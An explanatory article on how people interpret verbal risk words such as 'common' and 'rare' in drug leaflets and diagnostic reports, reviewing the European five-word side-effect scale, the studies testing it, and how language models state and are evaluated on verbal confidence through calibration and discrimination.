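# Verbal risk labels in medicine and how clinical AI should state diagnostic uncertainty

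## What a statement of medical uncertainty can mean

Medical risk often reaches people in words rather than numbers. A package leaflet lists a side effect as "common", a radiologist writes that a shadow on the lung is "probably" benign, and a chatbot answers that a rash is "most likely" eczema. Since the 1960s, researchers have asked people which numbers they attach to such words, and the answers vary widely. Authorities have tried to fix the meanings. European guidance from 1998, for example, tied five words to set frequencies of drug side effects. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now use the same words when they write about diagnoses.

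Verbal descriptors are words, such as "common" and "rare", that stand for how often a side effect occurs. Certainty phrases are words in a diagnostic report, such as "probably" or "consistent with", that express how likely a finding or diagnosis is. Verbal confidence is an AI model's own written estimate, in words or as a number, of how likely its answer is to be correct.

### Three statements that sound alike

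The meaning of the sentence "pneumonia is likely" depends on where it appears. In the leaflet of a drug that suppresses the immune system, it would describe the people who take the drug, many of whom get pneumonia. In a chest X-ray report, it is about one woman, who either has pneumonia or does not, and it gives the radiologist's probability that she does. When a language model writes it in reply to a clinician's query, it may describe the reply itself, with "likely" giving the chance that the model's answer, "pneumonia", is right.

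Confidence in the answer "pneumonia" is the same as the probability of pneumonia, but confidence in other answers can differ from it. A model that answers "not pneumonia" with 90% confidence is putting the probability of pneumonia at 10%. Confidence can also apply to a probability estimate, as when a doctor is quite sure that the chance of pneumonia is about 30%. A clinician who reads "pneumonia, likely" under an AI system's analysis of an image could take it to mean that most patients with such an image have pneumonia, that this patient probably has it, or that the system is usually right when it writes this, and the probability may be different for each reading.

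Word choice can help show which kind of uncertainty a speaker means. In *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016) distinguished likelihood terms ("chance", "likely", "probability") from confidence terms ("sure", "confident", "certain"). Reviewing this research in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, Teigen (2022) reports their finding that writers in two volumes of the New York Times put numbers on likelihood terms, and backed them with outside evidence, much more often than they did with confidence terms. In an experiment, people asked to explain why they were some percentage "confident" cited their knowledge, memory or skill, while people explaining why an outcome was "likely" talked more about frequencies and other things beyond their control. On this pattern, "pneumonia is likely" sounds like a statement about the patient or the disease, even when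 a model has produced it as a rating of its own answer.

The meaning of a verbal probability also depends on the number of alternatives. Teigen points out that scales that give "likely" or "even chance" a fixed band of percentages assume a yes-or-no question. In a large raffle where everyone holds one ticket, all the players have an even chance, though each one's chance is far below 50%. Diagnosis often involves several alternatives too. If a doctor gives pneumonia a 40% probability and three other explanations 20% each, pneumonia is the most likely diagnosis, but the patient probably does not have it.

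### Counts, and the groups behind them

A natural frequency is a risk given as a count in a stated group, such as "3 in 100 people who take this medicine". The group in which the frequency was measured is its reference class. A bare "3%" doesn't specify the reference class, so readers have to guess whether it means 3% of patients, doses or days. A word such as "common" omits the number as well.

One patient belongs to many reference classes. Suppose, with invented figures, that pneumonia is present in 5 in 100 people who see a family doctor with a cough, 20 in 100 of those who are also over 70 and have a fever, and 70 in 100 of those whose X-ray also shows a shadow. A 75-year-old with all these features belongs to all three classes, and all three rates can be correct. The narrowest class fits her best, but it contains the fewest people, so its rate is the least reliable. *Medical decision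 analysis for personalized oncology at the patient bedside* describes this difficulty in cancer care, where trials test hypotheses about the average patient and subgroup results are unreliable, but a bedside decision requires a probability for one person. Clinicians routinely move from group rates to individual patients, mostly by intuition.

### Why one word gets many numbers

The medical literature on the problem goes back at least to Bryant and Norman's *Expressions of Probability* (1980), a one-page letter in the New England Journal of Medicine. *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability* (Kong, Barnett and colleagues, 1986) used a nationwide computer network to collect percentages for 12 expressions from physicians, medical students and other professionals. The median values were almost the same in each group. *Words or numbers* (O'Brien, 1989) asked British general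 practitioners how they would understand 23 phrases when telling a patient about the chance of a headache from a drug, and set some of the results beside the earlier ones. The table adds averages for lay readers from a systematic review, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021).

| Word | Bryant and Norman, mean | O'Brien, 52 GPs, median | Andreadis and colleagues, lay readers, pooled mean |
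|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | 77% | 75% | 70% |
| Likely | 73% | 70% | 72% |
| Possible | 47% | 25% | 43% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 13% | 18% |

The typical values given for "likely" agree, but individual answers vary. Half of O'Brien's doctors put "likely" between 60 and 80%, and the middle half of their answers for "significant chance" ran from 23 to 70%. Andreadis and colleagues found that lay people's values for "probable" ranged from 20 to 100% in the studies that reported individual answers. The GPs also did not use "likely" and "unlikely" symmetrically, since their medians for the two terms add up to 83% rather than 100%.

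*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) is the widest pooling of results. It combines 21 studies from 1967 to 2018 and gives an average for each of 35 expressions that at least four of the studies tested. The averages rise fairly evenly from 7.24% for "impossible" to 94.79% for "definite". The 7% average for "impossible" suggests that people assign these numbers loosely. Vogel and colleagues cautiously call the result a common lexicon. That seems fair for the order of the words, since in work they cite, British, Greek and Malaysian respondents ranked 23 expressions similarly but gave them quite different numbers.

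The lexicon is much weaker as a dictionary for writing to patients. For 29 of the 35 expressions, the studies disagreed by more than chance would explain. More than half of the samples consisted wholly or mainly of students, and only one consisted of patients (100 Canadians with cancer). The pooled analysis also left out frequency words such as "rare" and "commonly", so the lexicon gives no numbers for the words used to describe how often side effects occur. Even a precise average is a poor guide to how an individual reader will interpret a word.

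Part of the spread comes from vagueness. A probability word covers a range with fuzzy edges, and people place those edges differently. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* gives the example of one person who uses "likely" for anything from 50% up and another who uses it only from 75%. Each may be fairly consistent over time, so neither has much reason to notice the difference. Training can shift the edges. In *Words and numbers*, which covered 197 students, medical students gave "probably" a median of 8 out of 10 and journalism students gave it a median of 7, with a quarter of the journalism students at 5 or below. Doctors do have some sense of which words are ambiguous. When O'Brien asked his GPs to rate the ambiguity of each phrase, their ratings closely matched the actual spread of answers (a rank correlation of 0.86).

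Readers also adjust their interpretation of a risk word to fit how common they expect the event to be (its base rate). O'Brien recounts an experiment by Mapes in which GPs put a number on "rare" side effects. For beta-blockers, a class of heart drug, 59.4% of them took "rare" to mean less than 1 in 1,000, but for antihistamines only 20.7% did. Patients lack the knowledge of each drug that lets a doctor make this adjustment.

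The effect of severity is less clear because studies have found effects in both directions. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and language models express doubt, cites experiments in which people took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, though the two were equally prevalent. Andreadis and colleagues found a small effect in the opposite direction, with lay readers putting a "rare" severe event at 10.1% and a "rare" mild one at 14.1%. Base rates probably explain the conflict. People expect severe events to be uncommon, which lowers their estimates, and the upward effect appears when experimenters hold prevalence constant.

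Politeness is a plausible cause of that upward effect. Doctors soften bad news, so they may call a tumour "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and keep "probably" for cases where they are nearly certain. According to Teigen, patients often recognise this and adjust their estimates upwards, while those who take the words literally underestimate the risk. A reader who makes the same adjustment for a language model assumes a motive the model may not have, and would overestimate the risk if the model's "possible" was accurate.

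Patients also differ in how they interpret the same word. Mazur and Merz (1994), in *Patients' interpretations of verbal expressions of probability*, asked patients what odds they would understand by "rare" if a physician used it to describe a bad outcome of surgery. Each patient was randomly assigned to consider death, severe heart attack or severe pneumonia as the outcome. Their answers varied with age, education, perceived health and recent experience of illness, which someone writing for a general audience can't know about each reader.

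Two phrases can also stand for the same probability but lead people to give different advice. Teigen describes an experiment about Marianne, who is considering a new and controversial treatment for migraine. When people were told there was "some possibility" it would help, nearly all would advise her to try it. When they were told this was "quite uncertain", a third would. Both phrases correspond to a probability of about 30 to 35%. When people were given only the number, 58% recommended the treatment.

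### How a language model comes to state a confidence

A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, computing a probability for every possible next token before the software picks one. If a user asks how sure the model is, in percent, it generates a reply such as "85%" in the same way it generated the answer. Researchers either ask for the rating in the prompt or, as Ulmer and colleagues describe, train the model further so that it expresses uncertainty without being asked. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) offers ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%), with "Likely" at 60 to 70%. Lay readers' average for "likely" in the table above is 72%, just above that range, so even if a model used the scale perfectly, the average reader would slightly overestimate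 the probability when it wrote "likely".

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, studied Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model, as it rated its confidence in its answers to trivia questions. They copied the model's internal state at the line break after a low-confidence answer to the same position after a high-confidence answer. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. This suggests that the model formed an assessment while answering and used it later to state its confidence. Token probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, so the assessment was more than a copy of them.

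A model's stated confidence can still be a poor measure of its uncertainty. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models state near-maximum confidence almost regardless of whether they are right, even though their internal signals are more informative. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) found that a model can give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, yet phrase each with a certainty that does not reflect the disagreement.

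No one has counted anything in these cases. A figure such as "3 in 100 people who take this medicine" comes, or should come, from a trial in which someone counted the people affected. An "85%" from a language model is generated text. It can be read as a frequency only after someone collects many answers given with that same figure and checks how many were right.

### Calibration and discrimination

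That check tests calibration, the agreement between stated probability and outcome. If a model is calibrated, about 70 of every 100 answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

Suppose a model answers 100 diagnostic questions, states 90% confidence every time, and gets 70 right. It is overconfident by 20 percentage points. With varied confidence levels, the usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the answers:

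$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. The example has a single group, so the ECE is $|0.70 - 0.90| = 0.20$.

A second model that gives the same 100 answers but states 70% confidence every time has an ECE of zero. Its stated confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, since the 30 errors carry the same label as the 70 correct diagnoses. A doctor with time to double-check 30 cases would have to choose them at random.

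This model lacks discrimination, which researchers often measure by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If the confidence never varies, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. An AUROC of 1.0 means that every right answer carries higher confidence than every wrong one. The overconfident model also scores 0.5. Relabelling every "90%" as "70%" fixes its calibration but leaves its AUROC unchanged, because the new label adds no information about any single case.

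A third model might state 90% on 60 of the questions and get 54 right, and state 40% on the other 40 and get 16 right. It also has 70 correct answers and an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is about 0.79, and the doctor knows which 40 cases to look at first. A model can also discriminate well but be terribly calibrated. If it stated 99% on every right answer and 98% on every wrong one, it would have a perfect AUROC, but anyone who took its numbers literally would be badly misled.

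In the trivia experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 12 percentage points on average (ECE 0.12). When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, its confidence was higher for the right answer in about 71 of 100 pairs (AUROC 0.71). The reference class for both figures is trivia questions. A hospital that wants to read a model's "90%" as "right 90 times in 100" needs a count of how often such answers were right in cases like its own.

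## The European five-word scale for side effects

Drug side effects seem well suited to a fixed vocabulary, because trials measure how often each effect occurs and a regulator can tell every drug company which word to use for which frequency. The European Commission did this in September 1998, in a guideline on the readability of package leaflets, the folded sheets that European law requires in every medicine pack. The guideline gave companies five verbal descriptors they could use for how often a side effect occurs, each tied to a band of frequencies.

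| Word | Official band | People affected per 10,000 who take the medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | 1,000 or more |
| Common | 1% to under 10% | 100 to 999 |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to under 1% | 10 to 99 |
| Rare | 0.01% to under 0.1% | 1 to 9 |
| Very rare | under 0.01% | fewer than 1 |

The boundaries fall by a factor of ten at each step. A side effect that 2 in 100 people get is "common", and one that 2 in 1,000 get is "uncommon".

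### Where the bands came from

The Commission adopted an existing scale. *Guidelines for Preparing Core Clinical Safety Information on Drugs* (1995), from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), had recommended the same five categories, with "very common" and "very rare" optional. The CIOMS working group met five times between 1992 and 1994. It included eight drug companies, regulators from eight countries and the World Health Organization's drug-monitoring centre in Uppsala, but no patients' organisation.

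The group was writing for doctors and pharmacists. It was designing the safety summary that a manufacturer keeps for each drug and draws on for its data sheets in every country. It wanted side effects listed by body system, in order of decreasing frequency. The five words work well enough as headings for such a list, because a prescriber who scans it learns which effects are most likely, whatever percentage she takes "common" to mean.

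Wide bands also suited the data. CIOMS warned that estimates for anything less frequent than "common" would have to come from very large later studies or from spontaneous reports, which doctors send in once a drug is on sale. With those reports, nobody knows exactly how many people took the drug or how many cases went unreported, so the group asked companies to say which kind of source an estimate came from. A leaflet that prints only "rare" leaves this out, even though the count behind "rare" is usually much less reliable than the count behind "common".

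The working group ranked 39 criteria for deciding when a suspected side effect belongs in the summary, but the passage that sets out the five words cites no study of how people interpret them. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004), in *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients*, wrote that the Commission's guideline "appeared not to be evidence based". In the experiment that O'Brien had already recounted in 1989, only about a fifth of GPs took a "rare" side effect of antihistamines to mean less than 1 in 1,000, which later became the official upper limit for "rare".

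### Tests with the public and with patients

Researchers at the universities of Reading and Leeds ran most of the early tests, which share a design. One group reads the word, another reads a matching number, and both estimate the chance of the side effect. In *Provision of information about drug side-effects to patients*, a letter in the Lancet, Berry, Raynor and Knapp (2002) reported four studies with more than 750 people. The words led to "gross overestimation of risk", and the three researchers said that leaflets should not use them until someone had studied how patients taking the drugs interpret them.

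*Communicating risk of medication side effects* (Berry, Knapp and Raynor, 2003) reports two experiments in which nearly 500 members of the public imagined that a doctor had given them a prescription. In the first, people who read that a side effect was "very common" estimated a considerably higher risk than people who read a comparable number. This held for adults aged up to 40, 41 to 60 and over 60. The second experiment used "common" and "rare", and only 7 of 180 people gave an estimate inside the official band. This count is more informative than an average, which a few wild guesses could inflate.

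Invented scenarios may not show how patients judge real risks, because someone imagining a sore throat has little reason to think hard about the risk. Knapp and colleagues therefore recruited 120 people from cardiac rehabilitation clinics at two Leeds hospitals. All were taking a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, after a heart attack or bypass surgery. Each person read a short statement about one side effect of their own medicine. Half read about constipation, which had a risk of 2.5% in trials. The other half read about pancreatitis, a much more serious inflammation of the pancreas, which had a risk of 0.04%, or 4 in 10,000. Within each half, 30 people saw the risk described with a word and 30 saw it as a number.

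| Side effect | Measured rate | Mean estimate, given the word | Mean estimate, given the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constipation ("common") | 2.5% | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| Pancreatitis ("rare") | 0.04% | 18.0% | 2.1% |

People who read that pancreatitis was a rare side effect of the statin they took every day put their chance of getting it at nearly one in five. They had taken the drug for a median of six months, and one would expect that experience to have lowered their estimates. They also rated the risk to their health higher than the group given numbers did, and were less satisfied with the information.

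The effect on decisions was weaker. Patients who read that constipation was "common" were more likely to say the information would influence whether they kept taking the drug. The difference for pancreatitis could easily have been due to chance.

### People given the number overestimated too

Giving patients numbers does not seem to solve the problem. The patients in the last column of the table could reread the number while they answered, but their average estimate was still three times the true rate for constipation and about fifty times the true rate for pancreatitis.

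Some of the overestimation may reflect people's beliefs about their own risk rather than misreading. The question asked for the probability that "YOU" (capitalized in the original) would get the side effect, and a person can accept that 2.5% of people get constipation from a statin while believing that she is more prone to it than most. A few high answers can also inflate the average. In a group of 30, a single answer of 50% adds about 1.7 percentage points to the mean, so one or two people could account for most of the 2.1% for pancreatitis. Asking for a percentage might lead people to answer with at least 1%, but Knapp and colleagues found in earlier work that telling people they could go below 1% made no significant difference.

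All these distortions apply to both groups, so they can't easily explain the gap between them. People given the number still overestimated the true rates, but by 82% less for constipation and 89% less for pancreatitis than people given the word.

Knapp, Gardner and colleagues (2009), in *Perceived risk of medicine side effects*, tested words, percentages and natural frequencies on users of a cancer charity's website. In one experiment, 148 people imagined taking the chemotherapy drug Taxol, and in another, 137 people judged side effects of the painkiller ibuprofen. In both experiments, people given words made the highest estimates of risk. There was some evidence that people made more accurate estimates with natural frequencies than with percentages.

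### Ten trials pooled

Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), who work at a German institute that writes health information for the public, combined the randomised trials, ten from seven articles, in the meta-analysis *Words or numbers? Communicating risk of adverse effects in written consumer health information*. The table gives the pooled differences between people who read a word and people who read a number. Willingness to take the medicine was measured on a six-point scale.

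| Word | How much higher the word group's estimate was, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | How much more willing the number group was to take the medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | 31.5 (19.8 to 43.3) | 1.45 points |
| Common | 35.4 (30.8 to 39.9) | 0.90 points |
| Uncommon | 11.2 (5.7 to 16.7) | no pooled figure |
| Rare | 10.1 (4.6 to 15.6) | 0.39 points |

The 35-point gap for "common" is more than three times the top of the official band. The gap for "rare" is smaller, at 10 points, but much larger in proportion to the risk, which is by definition below 0.1%. Results for "very common" varied widely between trials, partly because the trials used different underlying frequencies, so that figure is the least certain of the four. Numbers also increased people's satisfaction with the information by about half a point on the six-point scale, and this result hardly varied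 between trials.

Büchter and colleagues also found that the share of people in the number groups who gave the right figure ranged from 9% to 50% in the trials that reported it. Overestimation is therefore common across these trials even when people are shown the number, and is not limited to the Leeds clinics.

The evidence is narrow, however. All ten trials came from two groups of UK researchers with an interest in testing the European words, and all used convenience samples, meaning people who were easy to recruit. Only the statin study recruited patients from a clinic and asked about a drug they were taking, although some of the cancer website's users were also taking the medicine in their scenario. Participants answered single questions straight after reading, and no trial followed them up.

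That matters most for the last column of the table, where the 1.45 points reflect what people said they would do about a drug that most of them would never take. Büchter and colleagues doubt that changing the wording alone would detectably affect behaviour. They cite another systematic review in which informing patients about benefits and harms had no significant overall effect on whether they started or continued a medicine.

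Badly framed risks can change behaviour. In 1995, British doctors' letters and news reports warned that newer contraceptive pills raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. The absolute increase was 0.014 percentage points, but many women stopped taking the pill, and unwanted pregnancies and abortions followed. But that scare arose from a relative risk reported without its baseline, and it received national publicity that no leaflet gets.

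An experiment in Singapore gives some reason to doubt the effect on decisions. Cheung, Wee and colleagues (2010), in *Risk communication in clinical trials*, asked 240 cancer and arthritis patients whether they would join a hypothetical trial of a painkiller. About a third agreed, whether they read the side-effect risks as words (36%), percentages (33%) or frequencies (35%). With around 80 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points, so it doesn't refute the British results, but it suggests that the effect on decisions is smaller or less dependable than the effect on estimates.

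The evidence for overestimation doesn't come only from the two British groups. The review by Andreadis and colleagues also drew on studies from the United States, Australia and elsewhere. In that review, lay readers put "rare" at 10% on average, "uncommon" at 18%, "common" at 59% and "very common" at 60%. Those averages include uses of the words outside drug leaflets.

### Five words, two meanings

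"Common" and "very common" are almost the same in those averages, although "very common" starts at a frequency ten times higher on the official scale. The pattern is clearer in *How does the side-effect information in patient information leaflets* (Webster, Weinman and Rubin, 2017), which reports a national survey of 1,003 adults aged 18 to 65. A polling company surveyed them in spring 2016, using quotas to match the population of England.

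One part of the survey gave respondents the words alone and asked how many out of 10,000 people taking an imaginary drug would get a side effect. This avoids two weaknesses of the earlier tests, because the question is about people in general and respondents can write a very small risk as a whole number. For a mild effect such as a headache, 84% correctly put "very common" above 1 in 10, but 81% put "common" there too. "Common", "likely" and "high chance" produced nearly the same spread of numbers, with or without "very" in front, and "uncommon", "rare" and "unlikely" produced a second, different spread. Many readers seem to learn little more from these words than whether a side effect is likely or unlikely.

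The better question reduced the error. Andreadis and colleagues calculate that about 70% of answers on average fell outside the official band in two studies with 1,053 participants, nearly all of them from this survey. In the 2003 experiment, 96% did. Part of the improvement comes from including "very common", for which every answer of 10% or more counts as correct.

The survey also asked people how likely they would be to get a side effect from a new drug, with the number shown next to the word, as in current leaflets. More than half (51.9%) thought they would be likely or very likely to get a "very common" side effect, and 45.0% thought the same of a "common" one, although the stated risk was only up to 1 in 10. The share again dropped sharply between "common" and "uncommon", to 8.1%, and was 5.8% for "rare" and 4.1% for "very rare".

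Whether respondents understood a word correctly was only weakly related to what they expected for themselves. People who thought that medicines generally do harm, or that their own bodies were sensitive to them, expected more side effects at most or all levels of the scale. Webster and colleagues conclude that people form these expectations largely independently of the numbers. The survey may understate the connection between understanding and expectation, since it asked about headaches or nausea in one part and dizziness in the other. If the conclusion holds, a reader who learns the right frequency may still expect to be one of those affected, and expecting a symptom can help to bring it on (the nocebo effect).

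### How severity changes the reading

Andreadis and colleagues found that severity had a small effect on how people interpreted "common", as it did for "rare". Their estimates for "common" averaged 50.5% for a mild event and 43.1% for a severe one. In the English survey, people gave lower numbers for severe side effects for every word. Readers again seem to be adjusting for base rates.

The adjustment for severity is far too small to bring anyone's estimate into the official band. In the 2003 experiment by Berry and colleagues, people overestimated the risk in both the mild and the severe scenarios. But because of the adjustment, a leaflet that lists nausea and seizures under the same heading conveys two different frequencies, though the regulator meant one.

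Personal expectations followed a different pattern. Respondents in the survey by Webster and colleagues were about as likely to expect kidney failure as dizziness when the descriptor was the same. The one clear exception was "rare", where the difference went in the opposite direction. With that descriptor, 55% thought dizziness very unlikely to happen to them, but only 44% thought so of kidney failure. The printed number may have made respondents rely less on base rates to lower their estimates. Fear of a serious outcome may also counteract that adjustment when people think about themselves.

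### Choosing a word for a number

A company writing a leaflet starts with a frequency and chooses a word for it. Cheung and colleagues had their 240 patients do the same, giving them five frequencies in mixed order and asking which of the European words best described each.

| Frequency | Official word | Patients who chose it | Most frequent choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | Very common | 56% | Very common |
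| 1 in 40 | Common | 49% | Common |
| 1 in 200 | Uncommon | 29% | Common (45%) |
| 1 in 4,000 | Rare | 24% | Uncommon (34%) |
| 1 in 20,000 | Very rare | 42% | Very rare |

Agreement is much better here than when people turn words into numbers. A random guess among five options is right one time in five, and the patients could see the whole scale, so they could put the largest risk at the top and the smallest at the bottom. They had also just read a card that gave the imaginary trial's side effects in words, percentages and frequencies together. Even so, fewer than a third gave the official answer for 1 in 200 or for 1 in 4,000, and the most common answer in each case was one grade too high.

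Taken literally, the two results conflict, although they look like the same error. Someone who reads "common" as 50% should call a risk of 1 in 200 rare, or very rare. Instead, nearly half of these patients called it common. If readers gave each word a fixed value that was simply higher than the Commission's, they should have chosen words that were too low in the reverse test.

One explanation is that side effects seem frequent to people however the risk is stated. The statin patients who read "2.5%" estimated the risk at 8.1%, so they overestimated it even when given a number. A patient who finds 1 in 200 worryingly high may call it "common" to express that worry, without meaning that half of all patients are affected. The samples also differ, since the Singapore patients had cancer or arthritis and most of the people in the word tests were healthy British adults. Giving both tasks to the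 same people would settle whether the conflict is real, but nobody seems to have done this.

### Doctors, pharmacists and lawyers

The scale began as a tool for professionals. In *Interpretation of recommended risk terms*, Berry, Holden and Bersellini (2004) gave doctors a prescribing scenario with one of the five European words, and the doctors also significantly overestimated the risk. A second experiment used a different set of six labels, proposed by Kenneth Calman when he was England's chief medical officer. Both doctors and lay people overestimated the risk, but doctors did so by less.

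The results from Germany are worse. Ziegler, Hadlak and colleagues (2013), in *Verständnis von Nebenwirkungsrisiken im Beipackzettel* ("Understanding of side-effect risks in the package leaflet"), sent a questionnaire to 1,000 doctors, pharmacists and lawyers, and 60.4% replied. Respondents gave percentages for the terms that the German drug regulator uses for "common", "uncommon" and "rare". The shares who matched the official definitions of these three terms were 5.8%, 1.9% and 1.9% among pharmacists, 3.5%, 0.3% and 0.9% among doctors, and 0.7%, 0% and 0.7% among lawyers. Agreement was even lower when the questionnaire did not mention side effects, so the context helps a little.

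This study is valuable because it comes from outside the two British groups and concerns words in another language. Most doctors and pharmacists would apparently misread the same word in the same direction as patients, so the scale can't be defended on the grounds that a patient who misreads the leaflet can ask one of them. They could look up the rate, but only if they realised that "common" has a technical meaning.

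### Why the definition does not reach the reader

The Commission's definition helps a company's writer turn a frequency into a word, but it doesn't help a patient turn the word back into a frequency. A writer who finds that pancreatitis affects 0.04% of patients looks up the band and prints "rare". The patient reads "rare" without the table and can't tell from the word that a table exists. She might look up an unfamiliar technical term, but she has used "rare" all her life, so she applies the meaning she already has.

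That everyday meaning doesn't extend to the frequencies that matter here, because three of the five official bands lie below 1%. Büchter and colleagues cite a study in general practice in which the lowest-rated phrases were "rarely", at 7.5%, and "almost never", at 9.9%. Even "impossible" averaged 7% in the pooled lexicon of Vogel and colleagues. These values are high partly because people were asked for percentages, but when the English survey asked for counts out of 10,000, most respondents still placed the low-risk words for mild effects between 11 and 1,000, or about 0.1% to 10%. English probably has no ordinary word that makes people think of 4 in 10,000.

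Writers and readers of a leaflet are also likely to have different comparisons in mind. When Knapp and colleagues ran their study, atorvastatin's leaflet had 26 side effects to list. Compared with the others on that list, an effect that occurs in 2.5% of patients is common. Patients don't have a list of rates, so they compare the effect with other things people call common, such as colds. Both uses of the word are correct, but the word alone doesn't show which comparison the writer meant.

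A patient who reads that headaches are "common" with a drug also can't tell from the word alone how many of them the drug causes. CIOMS thought it could be useful to list the most frequent events alongside their rates on placebo, since some have a high background incidence.

### Attempts to repair the scale

No alternative wording has fixed the problem so far, which suggests that the choice of words may not be the cause. "Likely" and "high chance" did no better than "common" in the English survey. In their overview *Patients' understanding of risk associated with medication use*, Berry, Raynor and colleagues (2003) report similar levels of misinterpretation for Calman's labels and for another scale that compared medical risks with lottery odds.

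Another option is to keep the words but change the bands to match how readers already interpret them. Knapp and colleagues suggested that "very common" might mean more than 50% and "common" 10 to 50%, but warned that this needed much more research. The change would bring the top two words closer to the averages in the word-to-number tests. But nearly every side effect would then fall under the words below "common", among which readers make few distinctions, and that is the range where prescribers most need to tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000. The proposal also conflicts with the Singapore results, in which nearly half of the patients would have called 1 in 200 "common".

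Dropping the words altogether also has drawbacks, because they break a long list into manageable sections and suit effects whose rates differ from trial to trial. Knapp and colleagues expected that a column of percentages, some to three or four decimal places, would put many patients off reading. Figures can also be hard to understand. When British regulators described the risk of blood clots from contraceptive pills as a number of cases in 100,000, fewer than one in eight women in higher education fully understood the wording.

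The researchers at Reading and Leeds repeatedly asked the European Commission between 2002 and 2004 to withdraw or amend its advice. The Commission's *Guideline on the readability of the labelling and package leaflet* (2009) replaced the 1998 text and gives an amendment to EU medicines law as the reason for the revision. The Commission kept the five words and added the numbers beside them.

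## Leaflets that give the word and the number together

The Commission's solution had a British precedent in *Always Read the Leaflet*, a 2005 report by a working group for the UK medicines regulator. It recommended that leaflets print a number next to each verbal risk label, which should spare patients from guessing what the company means by "common". European guidance moved toward the same practice in 2006 and again in the 2009 guideline.

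Companies now write leaflets from a European Medicines Agency (EMA) template. The template has a standard line for each of the five bands and a sixth for side effects whose frequency nobody can estimate.

| Line in the leaflet | Official band |
|---|---|
| Very common: may affect more than 1 in 10 people | 10% or more |
| Common: may affect up to 1 in 10 people | 1% to under 10% |
| Uncommon: may affect up to 1 in 100 people | 0.1% to under 1% |
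| Rare: may affect up to 1 in 1,000 people | 0.01% to under 0.1% |
| Very rare: may affect up to 1 in 10,000 people | under 0.01% |
| Not known: frequency cannot be estimated from the available data | none |

The agency is revising the template and, according to EMA's *Product-information (QRD) templates*, has held a public consultation on version 11. In August 2025, a joint task force of three drug-industry associations (IATF) sent in its *Submission of comments on draft QRD annotated template v11*.

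The format spread quickly in Britain. Harris, Dickinson and colleagues (2015), in *Changes in Side Effect Risk Communication in Patient Information Leaflets*, audited 100 leaflets in January 2013. Half were for the 50 medicines dispensed most often in England and Wales, and half were for newly licensed ones. All 50 of the leaflets for new medicines used the combined format, as did 33 of the 50 for widely used medicines. In a similar sample from 2006, only 4 of 50 leaflets gave any number.

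Twelve of the leaflets for widely used medicines still gave no frequency for side effects in any form, although companies had updated the leaflets in that half of the sample an average of just over a year earlier. Harris and colleagues suspect inertia but also point out that some older drugs lack reliable frequency data.

### Tests of the combined format

Peter Knapp, who led several of the trials, said in the University of York's *Judging the risk of medicine* (2015) that regulators adopted the format without evidence that it worked. The first test came in the same year as the European guideline. In *Communicating the Risk of Side Effects to Patients*, Knapp, Raynor and colleagues (2009) asked 187 users of Cancer Research UK's patient website to imagine taking tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug, and estimate the risk of four side effects. One group read a word such as "common", another read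 a frequency such as "less than 1 in 10 people", and the last group read both.

People who read only the frequency were more accurate than either of the other groups on two of the four side effects and on the chance of getting any side effect. They also rated tamoxifen as less of a risk to health. Compared with the combined group, they thought the information would have less impact on whether they used the drug.

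Büchter and colleagues included this trial in their meta-analysis and ran an extra analysis on it, which suggested that adding a word weakens a number's effect on how likely people think a side effect is and on how much the information influences their decision. This result isn't independent support, because it comes from about 100 of the same participants. The reviewers also thought of the comparison only after seeing the data.

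A larger trial, with 339 users of the same website, isolated the effect of the word in information about the drug paclitaxel (Taxol). The ISRCTN registry entry, *Are people's perceived risks of medicine side effects affected by the words* (2014), describes four versions of the text. One said that a side effect "may affect more than 1 in 10 people", and another put "Very common" in front of the same line. The other two replaced "may" with "will" because the researchers thought it was more accurate.

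*Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 27 studies, reports the results. Adding the word to the number raised people's estimates for every side effect they were asked about, and four of the differences were statistically significant. Changing "may" to "will" made no real difference.

Readers seem to treat the word and the number as separate pieces of evidence and settle somewhere in between. If they took the number as the definition of the word, the word should have had no effect. Someone who thinks "common" means about half the time may see "up to 1 in 10" beside it and decide that the true figure is higher than 1 in 10. Knapp cautioned that this was a single study of one medicine, with participants recruited online.

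Even so, the combined format is better than the word alone. *A systematic review of factors associated with side‐effect expectations from medical interventions* found two studies in which people expected more side effects, and worse ones, when they read words alone than when they read words with numbers. It also found two studies that compared the combined format with numbers alone. One had mixed results and the other showed no difference.

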